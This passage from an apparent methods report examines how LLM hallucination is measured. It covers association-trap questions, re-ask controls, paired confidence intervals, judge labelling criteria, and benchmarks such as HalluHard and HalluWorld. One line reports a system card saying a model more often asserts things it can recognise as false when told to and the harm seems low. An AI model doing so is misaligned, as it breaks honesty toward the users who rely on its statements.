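| Model and setting | Wrong, names only | Wrong, with profiles | Both probes right | Wrong when both probes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9 | 0.2 | 76.3 | 19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2 | 0 | 86.3 | 2.6 |
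| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2 | 3.4 | 59.5 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6 | 0 | 79.3 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5 | 0 | 97.1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.1 | 0 | 97.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8 | 0 | 85.5 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3 | 0 | 87.0 | 6.2 |

More thinking helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, GPT-5.2 a little and Gemini not at all. Gemini's low rates are hard to compare with the others because it helped write the questions. The prompt told models to choose one of the two names, so these rates apply to cases where a model can't abstain.

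### What passing the probes proves

In six of the eight configurations, more than half of the wrong answers were on questions where the model had passed both probes. The model failed both probes in at most 5.5% of the errors, so complete ignorance of the decisive fact explains few of them.

Lucky guesses could explain more of the errors, because the probes are yes-or-no questions. With low thinking, Claude passed both probes on 2,233 questions and got 424 of the main questions wrong. It passed exactly one probe on another 667 and got 266 of those wrong. Suppose that in all 667 cases it knew one fact and guessed the other. Since a coin-flip guess is right half the time, Claude would also have guessed one of the answers in about 667 of the 2,233 double passes. At the same error rate, those would account for about 266 of the 424 errors. This assumption is pessimistic, but lucky passes could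 be common enough that a tester should repeat each probe in several wordings.

Even a reliable pass shows only that the model can retrieve the fact when a question names one person and one prize. The main question involves two people and several details, and the model may fail to retrieve the same fact there. The answer alone can't show whether the model retrieved the fact but didn't use it, or never retrieved it.

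The control with profiles supports failed retrieval as the explanation. Errors nearly disappeared when the prompt included the relevant fact. Many should have remained if a strong association could easily override a fact the model had already retrieved. WikiProfile measures a similar failure to recall stored facts.

### The car-wash question

The second part of TrapQA is about everyday choices. For example, a user who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the user can't wash a car that is still at home.

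The researchers used common word associations to build 500 two-option questions. In one question, a tester is waiting to check a trailer's brakes, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the wrong action in 3.6% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning in 36.4%. On 211 of the questions, at least one of the four models chose wrong.

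A right answer doesn't prove that the model took the condition into account. A model that always recommends driving would answer the car-wash question correctly, but it would also recommend driving 50 metres to buy a gift card. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit, such as replacing a heavy couch with a lamp, removes the condition. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the action that the condition requires in 100% of responses when the condition applied, but also in 18% when it didn't. The figures were 92% and 31% for GPT-5.4, and 96% and 10% for human raters. TrapQA's everyday questions have no such controls, so some of the right answers may come from a general preference for one kind of action.

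The rest of the prompt can matter as much as the question. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "drive" in all 100 trials with a short reasoning template. When the same template was part of two longer prompts, the model answered "drive" in 0 of 20 trials with one prompt and 6 of 20 with the other.

### When an association outweighs the condition

The explanation behind TrapQA is that a frequent association can outweigh the condition in the prompt. Training text often links short distances with walking, and seldom mentions that a car has to be at the car wash. For this question, the central inequality is

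P(walk | *z*) / P(drive | *z*) ≳ [*π*(distance) / *π*(car)] × [*c*(distance) / *c*(car)] ≳ 1

Here *z* is the prompt, and ≳ means "at least roughly". *π*(distance) is how often the training text links a short distance with choosing how to travel based on distance. *π*(car) is how often it links washing a car with bringing the car along. Each link has its own *c*, the probability that the link, once active, leads to its answer. If the first link is five times as frequent and both values of *c* are 0.9, walking is about five times as likely as driving.

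The result depends on these assumptions:

- Only the two competing links matter.
- The prompt doesn't change the odds between them, so the training frequencies decide which one wins.
- Each link almost never produces the other's answer, and the tempting link leads to its answer at least as reliably as the correct one does.
- The tempting link is the more frequent one.

The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, which removes the condition's influence from the calculation. Li and colleagues' measurements contradict the strict form of that assumption. They tested seven open-weight models at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, comparing a trip to the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop. In every model, needing to wash the car reduced the odds of choosing to walk by a factor of about seven or more. Six of the seven still preferred walking at 100 metres, because the short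 distance had a stronger effect.

A looser version of the theory lets the prompt multiply or divide each link's weight by up to *B*. The tempting answer still wins if its link is more than *B*² times as frequent as the correct answer's, provided each link still leads mainly to its own answer. With *B* = 3, the threshold is nine times as frequent.

The researchers couldn't measure these frequencies because the models' training data is not public. A rough check with Scientist QA went against the simplest version of the theory, which is that models just favour familiar names. If so, they should do worse when the wrong scientist is the more famous one. GPT-5.2 with high thinking was wrong on 8.2% of those questions and 13.5% of the others, and all the other configurations showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that the association is between a person and a particular award, job or institution,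 which is plausible but untested.

### Hallucination or reasoning error

TrapQA classes both kinds of failure as hallucinations because in both the model follows a learned association instead of giving the answer that the prompt supports. But a hallucination is normally a false or unsupported statement, and "you should walk", the wrong answer to the car-wash question, is advice. Other researchers describe the car-wash failure as a problem of commonsense reasoning. *BrainBench* (2026) attributes it to models failing to use relevant knowledge that they have.

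The reasons a model gives can contain a hallucination. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), one response includes the false claim that difficulty walking would be the only reason to drive. The claim in another response, that walking 50 metres is faster and more convenient, may well be true.

Wrong answers to the everyday questions are better called reasoning errors than hallucinations, because a model can choose the wrong option without stating anything false. The error rates of 3.6% to 36.4% on these questions are therefore not hallucination rates. A wrong answer in Scientist QA does count as a hallucination, because choosing Einstein amounts to claiming that he never won the Nobel Prize. To measure hallucination in everyday advice, a tester would need to ask the model for its reasons and check them separately from its choice.

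## Scoring the tests and controlling for chance

Many of these tests alter questions that a model has answered correctly and count how many it then gets wrong. The count nearly always includes some questions that the model would have got wrong without the change, because models don't give the same answer every time. A re-ask control estimates how many by giving the model the unchanged questions again.

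### Losses without any change

Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 questions. The model always gets 368 right and 568 wrong, and it gets each of the other 64 right half the time. (These numbers and the later ones based on them are illustrative.) On the first attempt, it answers about 400 correctly, including about 32 of the 64. If the tester asks those 400 again in the same words, the model will get about 16 wrong, losing 4% of its correct answers even though neither the model nor the questions have changed.

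The model will also get about 16 of the other 600 questions right this time, so its accuracy is still 40%. But a tester who kept just the questions the model originally got right will see only the losses.

Suppose the tester rewords the 400 questions and the model gets 36 wrong, or 9%. The model would have missed about 16 without the rewording, so the rewording accounts for about 20 of the errors, or 5 of the 9 percentage points.

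The control should run at the same time as the altered questions. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) describes how staff at the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They annotated the responses to 22 questions by hand and found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases, though one model abandoned a coherent answer. Over ten weeks, however, an answer can change because the developer updated the model or the facts changed. Mixing the re-asked and altered questions in random order, each in a new conversation, keeps such changes from affecting one set more than the other.

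In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured variation over repeated attempts on a larger scale, giving 18 models 544 simple prompts six times each. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. More than half of the prompts include an image, and the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model on a trial panel had failed. The failure rates therefore don't carry over to factual recall, but the method of repeating each prompt does.

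Each prompt has two scores, the chance that one attempt is right and the chance that four attempts are all right. If *c* of *n* attempts were right, the second score is C(*c*, 4) / C(*n*, 4), where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to pick four attempts out of *n*. A model that got a prompt right five times out of six has a second score of 5/15, or one in three.

The published averages also give the result of a re-ask control. The second average divided by the first is the share of right answers that stay right through three more attempts, and the remaining share is the loss. The last column shows what the loss would be if a model had the same chance of failing on every prompt.

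| Model | Right on one attempt | Right on all four attempts | Right answers lost in three re-asks | Loss if all prompts were equally risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 1.9% | 12.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 2.0% | 18.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 76.3% | 8.7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 18.6% | 58.1% |
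| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 23.4% | 67.6% |

The strongest models lost few right answers because most of their failures were on prompts they nearly always got wrong, and those prompts seldom enter the set of originally correct answers. The control matters far more for the weaker models. A tester who gives Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite three rewordings of each prompt it got right should expect it to fail on about 23% of them even if rewording has no effect.

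A control is valid only for the settings the tester used. The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra come from its highest reasoning setting in the study. At the low setting, three re-asks overturned about 4.4% of its right answers, compared with 0.3% at the highest.

### Several attempts at the same question

A worst-case test, in which one wrong answer among several altered versions is enough to fail a question, needs a control with the same number of attempts. If each of the 400 questions had a 4% chance of failing on every re-ask, independently of the other attempts, the share that failed at least once in five re-asks would be

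1 − 0.96⁵ = 18.5%

That is 74 questions, with no rewording. In the example, though, all the failures come from 32 questions that the model gets right half the time. Five re-asks would catch about 31 of these, or 7.8% of the 400. The loss on a single re-ask is 4% in both cases, so a tester can't calculate the control for five attempts from the result of one. The only safe way to get the control is to ask the original question five more times.

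GPT-5's published results show that failures cluster on certain questions. In the test by Yu and colleagues, a single rewording made GPT-5 fail on 9.8% of the SimpleQuestions facts it had originally answered correctly. If failures were independent, five rewordings would have produced at least one failure on about 40% of those facts (1 − 0.902⁵), but the actual figure was 25.3%. On PopQA, the single-rewording rate of 7.3% would give about 32%, but the actual figure was 13.3%.

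This is probably because GPT-5 is unsure of some facts and confident of most. The scoring could also contribute, because a question can't count as a failure if the equivalence check keeps rejecting its rewordings.

Yu and colleagues report no control that re-asks the questions without rewording, so it is unclear how much of the 25.3% the rewording caused. If GPT-5 failed independently on 5.7% of plain re-asks, five re-asks would produce the same total. If its re-ask failures also cluster, the failure rate per re-ask would have to be higher than 5.7% to reach that total.

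They controlled for chance by turning off random sampling, so that the tested model would give the same answer to the same text. They argue that any failure must then come from the rewording. This is reasonable for the open-weight models. But the setting they name belongs to software for running those models, and they don't explain what they did for GPT-5, which OpenAI offers only as a service.

A control is useful even without random sampling. A model that gives the right answer only slightly more probability than a wrong one may switch to the wrong one after any change to the text, such as an added "please". Asking the same question again would not reveal this, because the model would repeat its first answer. The tester can instead use a trivial edit as the control and attribute only the extra failures to the rewording.

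Failures don't always cluster across versions of a task. Kelly and colleagues wrote four versions of each of their 136 tasks by changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Gemini 4 Carbon's average chance of getting a version right four times in a row was 93.8%. It passed all 16 attempts on 80.5% of the tasks, compared with the 77.4% (0.938⁴) expected if the versions failed independently.

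When Gemini answered a version correctly, it nearly always did so again on the same version, but that success was a poor guide to how it would do on the next one. The contrast with GPT-5 may be partly because all rewordings of a factual question depend on the same stored fact, whereas a new picture gives the model something new to misread. The researchers also kept a version only if at least one model on their panel had answered it incorrectly, which would have made the versions less alike.

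### Counting every outcome

A full score compares each question's original result with its later one, including for questions the model originally got wrong. Zhao and colleagues did this with reversed math problems, but classified answers only as right or wrong. A hallucination test needs a third category for abstentions. The table extends the example to all 1,000 questions.

| Original question | Reworded: right | Reworded: wrong | Reworded: abstained | Total |
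|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 364 | 22 | 14 | 400 |
| Wrong | 15 | 205 | 30 | 250 |
| Abstained | 13 | 27 | 310 | 350 |
| Total | 392 | 254 | 354 | 1,000 |

The rewording turned 22 right answers into hallucinations and 14 into abstentions, so a tester who looked only at the first row would report 36 failures. It also produced 27 hallucinations on questions where the model had originally abstained, which a test restricted to originally correct answers would miss. But 45 old hallucinations disappeared, so the total number of wrong answers rose from 250 to 254.

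The total helps estimate how often users will receive false answers, and the individual changes help someone who relies on a single answer judge whether it would stay the same if the question were reworded. The re-ask control should have the same nine cells, since some abstentions also turn into answers by chance.

Technical failures also need separate labels. Kelly and colleagues distinguish wrong answers from responses that a provider's safety filter blocked, responses that reached the length limit, and errors in the testing software. Claude Opus 5.5's provider blocked 1.6% of its attempts. Counting these as failures lowered the share of tasks on which it passed all 16 attempts from 67.4% to 63.0%. This scoring is fair in a reliability test, since the tasks are harmless. In a hallucination test, however, a blocked response contains no false statement, so counting it as a hallucination would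 inflate the hallucination rate.

The opposite mistake is to leave such responses out of the results, which makes a model that refuses the hard questions appear to hallucinate less. Testers should score each false-premise question together with its answerable control, because refusing both does not show that the model detected the false premise.

### How certain the difference is

In the 400-question example, the reworded and re-asked versions come from the same questions, so the tester should compare them in pairs. Suppose 10 questions fail both times. Then 26 fail only when reworded and 6 only when re-asked. Questions with the same result in both runs don't affect the difference. If *b* and *c* are the counts of the two kinds of one-sided failure and *n* is the number of questions, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

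[(*b* − *c*) ± 1.96 √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)] / *n*

With *b* = 26, *c* = 6 and *n* = 400, the difference is 5 points, with an interval from 2.3 to 7.7. Under McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired results like these, the probability that a fair coin would split 32 cases at least as unevenly as 26 to 6 is about 0.05%, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. With a quarter as many questions and the same proportions, the interval would be twice as wide and would include zero.

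The same formula applies to the table with abstentions. There were 49 new hallucinations and 45 that disappeared, so the rate rose by 0.4 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 2.3. The tester can't conclude that rewording raised or lowered the hallucination rate, even though it changed many individual answers.

Several attempts at one question, or several versions of it, don't count as separate questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 97.8% comes from 3,264 responses, and treating them all as independent would give a margin of error of about 0.5 points either way. Kelly and colleagues instead drew random samples of whole tasks, each with its four versions, and recalculated the score for each sample, which gave a margin of 1.5 points.

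A test that finds no failures still needs an interval. The 3/*n* limit applied earlier to Eliav's zero fabrications comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials, to 5% and solving for the failure rate *p*. A tester therefore needs about 300 different questions with no failures to show that the rate is below 1%.

Kelly and colleagues faced this problem with their most lenient measure, which requires only one right answer in 16 attempts. Fourteen of the 18 models scored 100% on it. Resampling perfect results gives 100% every time, which would wrongly suggest that there is no uncertainty, so they used the Wilson interval instead. For 136 tasks, it runs from 97.3% to 100%. The 3/*n* rule puts the lower limit slightly higher, at 97.8%, because the Wilson interval divides its 5% error between both ends.

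### Replacing old questions

Developers may include published test questions in training data, on purpose or by accident, which can distort a comparison in either direction. If a model was trained on the direct questions and their answers, its score on them rises, but its score on newly reversed versions may not. The gap between the two scores then overstates the model's difficulty reversing facts it learned in the ordinary way. If the model was also trained on the reversed versions, the gap may disappear without any general improvement.

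A false-premise test that uses invented terms is reliable only while nobody has written about those terms. Once the list is published, a later model can learn from it that "entermolecule chemistry" is made up, and would then be rejecting the term from ordinary recall.

Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their prompts and kept the other 432 private. They chose the public prompts to cover the same categories and levels of difficulty, and models rank in almost the same order on the public set as on the full set (a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be identical). They can therefore detect leaks, because a later model that does much better on the public prompts than on the private ones has probably trained on the public prompts.

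Someone without a private question set can write new questions by the same method as the old ones and compare a model's scores on the two sets. The new facts should be about as well known as the old ones. Otherwise, a lower score on the new questions may only mean that the new facts are more obscure, as the results for popular and obscure Wikipedia pages suggest.

### What the judge counts as a hallucination

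A careful comparison can still give the wrong answer if the labels are wrong. In many hallucination benchmarks, a program labels each response by checking it against a short reference answer. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* that this check can apply either of two criteria.

A response is a hallucination under reference faithfulness if it contains any claim that the reference doesn't support. It is a hallucination under factual correctness if one of its claims contradicts the reference or is both specific and false. The two criteria give different results when a response adds a true detail. The question in the table is where Oasis played its first concert, and the reference answer is "The Boardwalk".

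| Response | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| The Boardwalk | Sound | Sound |
| The Boardwalk, in August 1991 | Hallucination | Sound |
| The Boardwalk, in August 1985 | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| The Haçienda | Hallucination | Hallucination |

Faithfulness is the right criterion when the model must answer from a supplied document, but for closed-book questions it penalises correct information that is missing from the answer key.

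Valjakka and colleagues had three small open-weight models each answer the same 300 questions from the benchmarks TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, checking outside sources where necessary, and a second person independently labelled 300 of them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81, which at the hallucination rates in this sample means they disagreed on roughly one answer in ten.

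All the automatic methods agreed with the human labels much less than the two people agreed with each other. The researchers tested seven judge models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, with prompts for faithfulness and for correctness. For most combinations of judge and answering model, switching from faithfulness to correctness improved agreement with the human labels and made the judge less likely to flag sound answers. Using a more capable judge did not reliably avoid the problem, because the faithfulness prompt caused more errors in strong judges from some developers than in those from others.

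Measures of word overlap can do worse than a poorly instructed judge. ROUGE-L, for example, scores two texts by the longest series of words they share in the same order. If the correct answer is "The Boardwalk", the true response "Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk" scores 0.4, because only two of its eight words match. The false response "The Ritz" scores 0.5, because half of its words match. Valjakka and colleagues list earlier studies that used cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5 for this measure. A cut-off of 0.3 would accept both responses, and a rule that accepts scores of at least 0.5 would accept only the false one.

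These choices matter for altered questions because an alteration can change the form of a model's answer as well as whether it is correct. Yu and colleagues graded SimpleQuestions and TruthfulQA with a judge model but PopQA by exact match. If rewording a PopQA question led a model to write "USA" instead of "United States", the answer would count as a failure unless the answer key listed both.

Their rewriter's training had a similar weakness. The judge gave an answer 0 points if it matched the reference, 1 if it only abbreviated the reference or named a broader or narrower category, and 2 if it was wrong. The rewriter earned a reward for answers scored 1 as well as those scored 2, so it may have learned partly to elicit answers in an unexpected form.

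### Correcting for judge errors

A judge's errors distort low hallucination rates the most. If *h* is the true rate, *f* the share of sound responses that the judge wrongly flags and *m* the share of hallucinations that it misses, the measured rate is

*h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*f*

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 3% of sound responses and misses 10% of hallucinations. If a model hallucinates in 20% of responses, the measured rate is 20.4%. If it hallucinates in 2%, the measured rate is 4.7%, more than double the true rate. A judge that was accurate enough for older models may therefore be too inaccurate for newer ones that hallucinate less.

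The judge's errors have less effect on a comparison between ordinary and altered questions, provided its error rates are the same on both. If the true rate rises from 2% on ordinary questions to 6% on altered ones, the rate measured with this judge would rise from 4.7% to 8.2%, or 3.5 percentage points instead of 4.

But the judge's error rates may differ between the original and altered questions. Suppose the altered questions draw longer responses with more added details, and a judge with a faithfulness prompt wrongly flags 6% of sound responses instead of 3%. The measured rate would rise from 4.7% to 7.7% even if the model hallucinated as often as before. A re-ask control can't reveal this, because the unchanged questions don't draw the longer responses.

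To estimate *f* and *m*, people need to label a sample of responses that the judge passed and a sample that it failed, for ordinary and altered questions separately. The tester can then correct the measured rate *r*:

*h* = (*r* − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*)

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers that their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had marked wrong. It flagged 3% of them as possibly correct, which suggests that the judge seldom rejected good answers. The review did not cover the answers the judge accepted, so it can't be used to estimate how many of those were wrong. The 3% is also an average over all 18 models, and the share could be higher for the best models because they made few real errors.

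### A checklist for reading a result

Anyone judging a published result can look for the answers to these questions:

- **Control:** Did the testers re-ask the unchanged questions, with the same settings and as many attempts as the altered ones received?
- **Selection:** Did they keep only questions that the model first answered correctly, or questions that some model had failed?
- **Outcomes:** Do they separate wrong answers from abstentions, refusals and technical failures, and state what they divided by?
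- **Permission to abstain:** Did the prompt allow the model to decline, in the same words for both sets of questions?
- **Answerable controls:** How often did the model refuse a similar question that had a good answer?
- **Attempts:** Is the figure an average, or the worst of several versions? If it is the worst, how many versions were there?
- **Sample:** How many different facts or problems did they test, and does the confidence interval treat versions of the same one as a group?
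- **Validity:** Did people check that the altered questions, especially those that caused failures, had the answers in the key?
- **Labels:** Which criterion did the judge apply, and did people check both the responses it passed and those it failed?
- **Age:** Could the model have seen the questions, or the list of invented names, during training?

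## Whether low hallucination rates survive the tests

Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%) on AA-Omniscience v1.1, the current version of the test by Jackson and colleagues, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) and Command A+ (14%). Artificial Analysis still calculates this rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions that a model did not answer correctly.

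### What the published rates measure

The published scores for two of the leading models are enough to calculate the other denominators. The net score (right answers minus wrong ones) is 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. The figures below are approximate, and the column for attempts leaves out partially correct answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
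|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 4.6% | 7% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 24% | 69% |

Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than any other model on the list, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one. Argon, at the other extreme, gave wrong answers to roughly 2–4% of all questions. Its net score is outside the top three and so can't be above 46, which means it answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly.

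Argon's 4% is reliable for this kind of question. The test has 3,000 questions, each asked once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so the margin of error is about one percentage point. There is also little sign that developers trained on the published questions. Across 86 models in October 2026, net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

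Developers' own reports are less specific. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety and performance report that accompanies the model) that it abstains less than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions, giving more right answers but also more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. It also more often follows instructions to assert something it has the information to recognise as false, if the harm seems low. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. Notes on an earlier system card, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, describe separate tests for factual errors, errors about the input and false premises. Claude Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model on nearly all of Anthropic's honesty measures.

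OpenAI has published an even lower rate than Argon's. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which reports a rate of about 1% on LongFact without web search. LongFact tests long answers on topics that the web covers well. The rate is the share of claims in those answers that are hallucinated, so a model can lower it by adding many easy, true claims.

### What a fair comparison needs

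None of these rates shows what happens when the question changes. To find out, a tester would ask one model about the same facts using both ordinary and altered questions, allow it to abstain on either, and repeat the ordinary questions as a control.

The tester would also have to count abstentions separately, because right answers that turn into abstentions lower the rate by Jackson and colleagues' formula.

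Several studies come close to this design, but none of them altered the questions in AA-Omniscience.

| Study | Same facts or items in both versions? | Unchanged question repeated? | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calderon and colleagues, reversed facts | Yes | Yes, eight responses to each question | Left out of the grade |
| Faghih and colleagues, ordinary rewordings | Yes | No, but random sampling off | Counted separately |
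| Liang and colleagues, searched rewordings | Yes | Yes, with as many attempts | No way to abstain |
| Yu and colleagues, difficult rewordings | Yes | No | Possibly counted as errors |
| Sharma and colleagues, questions about documents | Yes | No | Identified among the failures |
| Jung and Gonen, invented concepts | Yes, each concept in several questions | No | Counted separately |

Faghih and colleagues' study is the most relevant here because it records right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each wording of a question. But it tested older models such as GPT-4.1, which gave wrong answers to half of the original questions, so it can't show whether a low hallucination rate survives rewording.

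Comparing a model's AA-Omniscience score with its score on a separate set of hard questions is weaker evidence. The second set may cover more obscure facts, require longer answers or use a stricter judge. HalluHard differs from AA-Omniscience in all three ways.

### Detailed answers with citations

HalluHard is closer to how professionals use chatbots. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations, and the other half from papers with 5 to 30. The programming questions are requests for help in Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

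The model must cite a source for its factual claims. After each of the first two answers, a second model reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up question, for three turns in all.

A judge system extracts individual claims, finds the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't fully support the claim. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper but described the benchmark's questions as time-sensitive. This counted as a hallucination because SimpleQA questions must have answers that don't change over time.

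In programming, the judge reviews a whole response at once for packages that don't exist, functions that a package doesn't contain, and invented options for real functions. One such error is enough to fail the response.

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three fields with citations, and checked up to five claims per response. They used all 200 programming questions. The table gives hallucination rates in per cent for some of the models, all released in the second half of 2025.

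| Model | Average | Programming | Law | Medicine | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking | 64.8 | 41.2 | 46.9 | 83.8 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 53.8 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with web search | 38.2 | 15.8 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5 | 62.5 | 67.1 | 95.7 | 92.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 30.2 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
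| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 31.7 | 46.0 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76.8 | 74.6 | 55.7 | 88.1 | 88.6 |

Web search lowered both averages a lot, but with search GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming.

The results for research questions show what search does and doesn't fix. The middle column below is calculated from the published rates for wrong references and for all hallucinations.

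| Model | Source doesn't exist as cited | Source exists but doesn't fully support the claim | All hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

With search, GPT-5.2 cited far fewer wrong or nonexistent papers, but it was just as likely as without search to cite a real paper that didn't support its claim. Claude improved on both. The sources they cited may explain part of the difference. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs that the models couldn't open.

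These rates include more than false statements. A true claim fails if the model attaches it to the wrong source, and so does a description that the source supports only in part. For legal questions, the judge is instructed to reject a citation with any wrong detail, such as the year. HalluHard therefore applies something close to what Valjakka and colleagues call reference faithfulness. This standard makes sense when a lawyer will rely on the citation, but it helps explain how a model can score 1% on LongFact and 65% on HalluHard.

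The judge agreed with human annotators on 97.0% of decisions about whether a source was real and 87.9% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. The two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the decisions about support. These figures come from only about 120 claims in ten research responses. Errors by the judge could noticeably affect the 29.6% for Claude with search, but they can't explain the 84.0% without it.

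### Errors in later turns

In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. In the research conversations, GPT-5.2 without thinking repeated 34 of its 166 wrong references (20%) in later turns. With thinking, it repeated 19 of 152 (12.5%), and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

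Repeated wrong references may not be the main cause, since most of them didn't reappear. Follow-up questions also tend to ask for more detail, which could raise the hallucination rate even if the first answer were perfect. In programming, where later questions often narrowed to one function or bug, the rate fell. A tester could separate the two explanations by asking the same follow-up after the original answer and after a corrected version of it.

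Thinking for longer did not consistently reduce hallucinations. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims without thinking, 28.8% at the low thinking setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Models that reason more also tend to write longer answers, which contain more claims that could be wrong.

Fan and colleagues ran a smaller test with 350 short questions to see whether models invent more about obscure things or nonexistent ones. One question was about the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real artwork by Abir Karmakar, and another was about which gallery represents an artwork that the researchers had made up. The models tended to abstain when the artwork or paper was invented and to hallucinate when it was real but obscure. The researchers suggest that a model's training data contains traces of the real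 ones, so a guess has some chance of being right.

A low hallucination rate on invented names may therefore be weak evidence of how a model handles obscure facts. Models also abstained much more often on the short questions than in the long conversations. A user who asks for a detailed, cited answer may rarely see the caution that a short factual test measures.

### A low average with a weak spot

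A closed-book test can't easily distinguish a fact the model never learned from one it failed to use. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by describing a small world in the prompt and asking about it. A program tracks the true state of the world, so no judge model has to grade the answers.

The questions cover three kinds of world. The grid-world test has 839 questions about rooms with objects and doors, and sometimes fire or flooding. The chess test has about 350 questions about board positions. The terminal test has 529 questions about long logs from software work. The table gives hallucination rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both with thinking turned on.

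| What the question tests | GPT-5.5, grid | GPT-5.5, terminal | Opus 4.6, grid | Opus 4.6, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the current observation | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 9.5% |
| Tracking earlier observations | 5.9% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 10.2% |
| Cause and effect | 25.3% | 0.9% | 25.2% | 10.4% |
| Noticing that the evidence is insufficient | 0.1% | 23.1% | 3.4% | 39.4% |
| Combining several sources | 2.7% | 1.9% | 4.7% | 9.4% |
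| All questions | 5.0% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 15.7% |

GPT-5.5's 5.0% hallucination rate in the grid worlds is low partly because the test has fewer or easier questions where the model is weak. If each of the five categories counted equally, its rate would be 6.9%. A user whose work consists mostly of predicting consequences would see a rate closer to 25%.

The type of question GPT-5.5 did worst on also differed between tests. Causal questions were its hardest in the grid worlds but among its easiest in the terminal test, probably because "causal" covers two different tasks. In the grid worlds, the model often has to predict what will happen, such as which floor tiles will still be passable after a flood spreads, whereas in the terminal logs it has to identify what caused something that has already happened.

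Questions that require abstention show the reverse pattern. GPT-5.5's error rate on them was 0.1% in the grid worlds and 23.1% in the terminal test (95% confidence interval about 16% to 32%). The published rates imply that these questions produced 24 of its 31 errors in the terminal test. GPT-5.4 wrote the terminal questions and rated whether each had a clear answer, so a few of those 24 may be faulty, but bad questions alone seem unlikely to explain the difference between the two rates.

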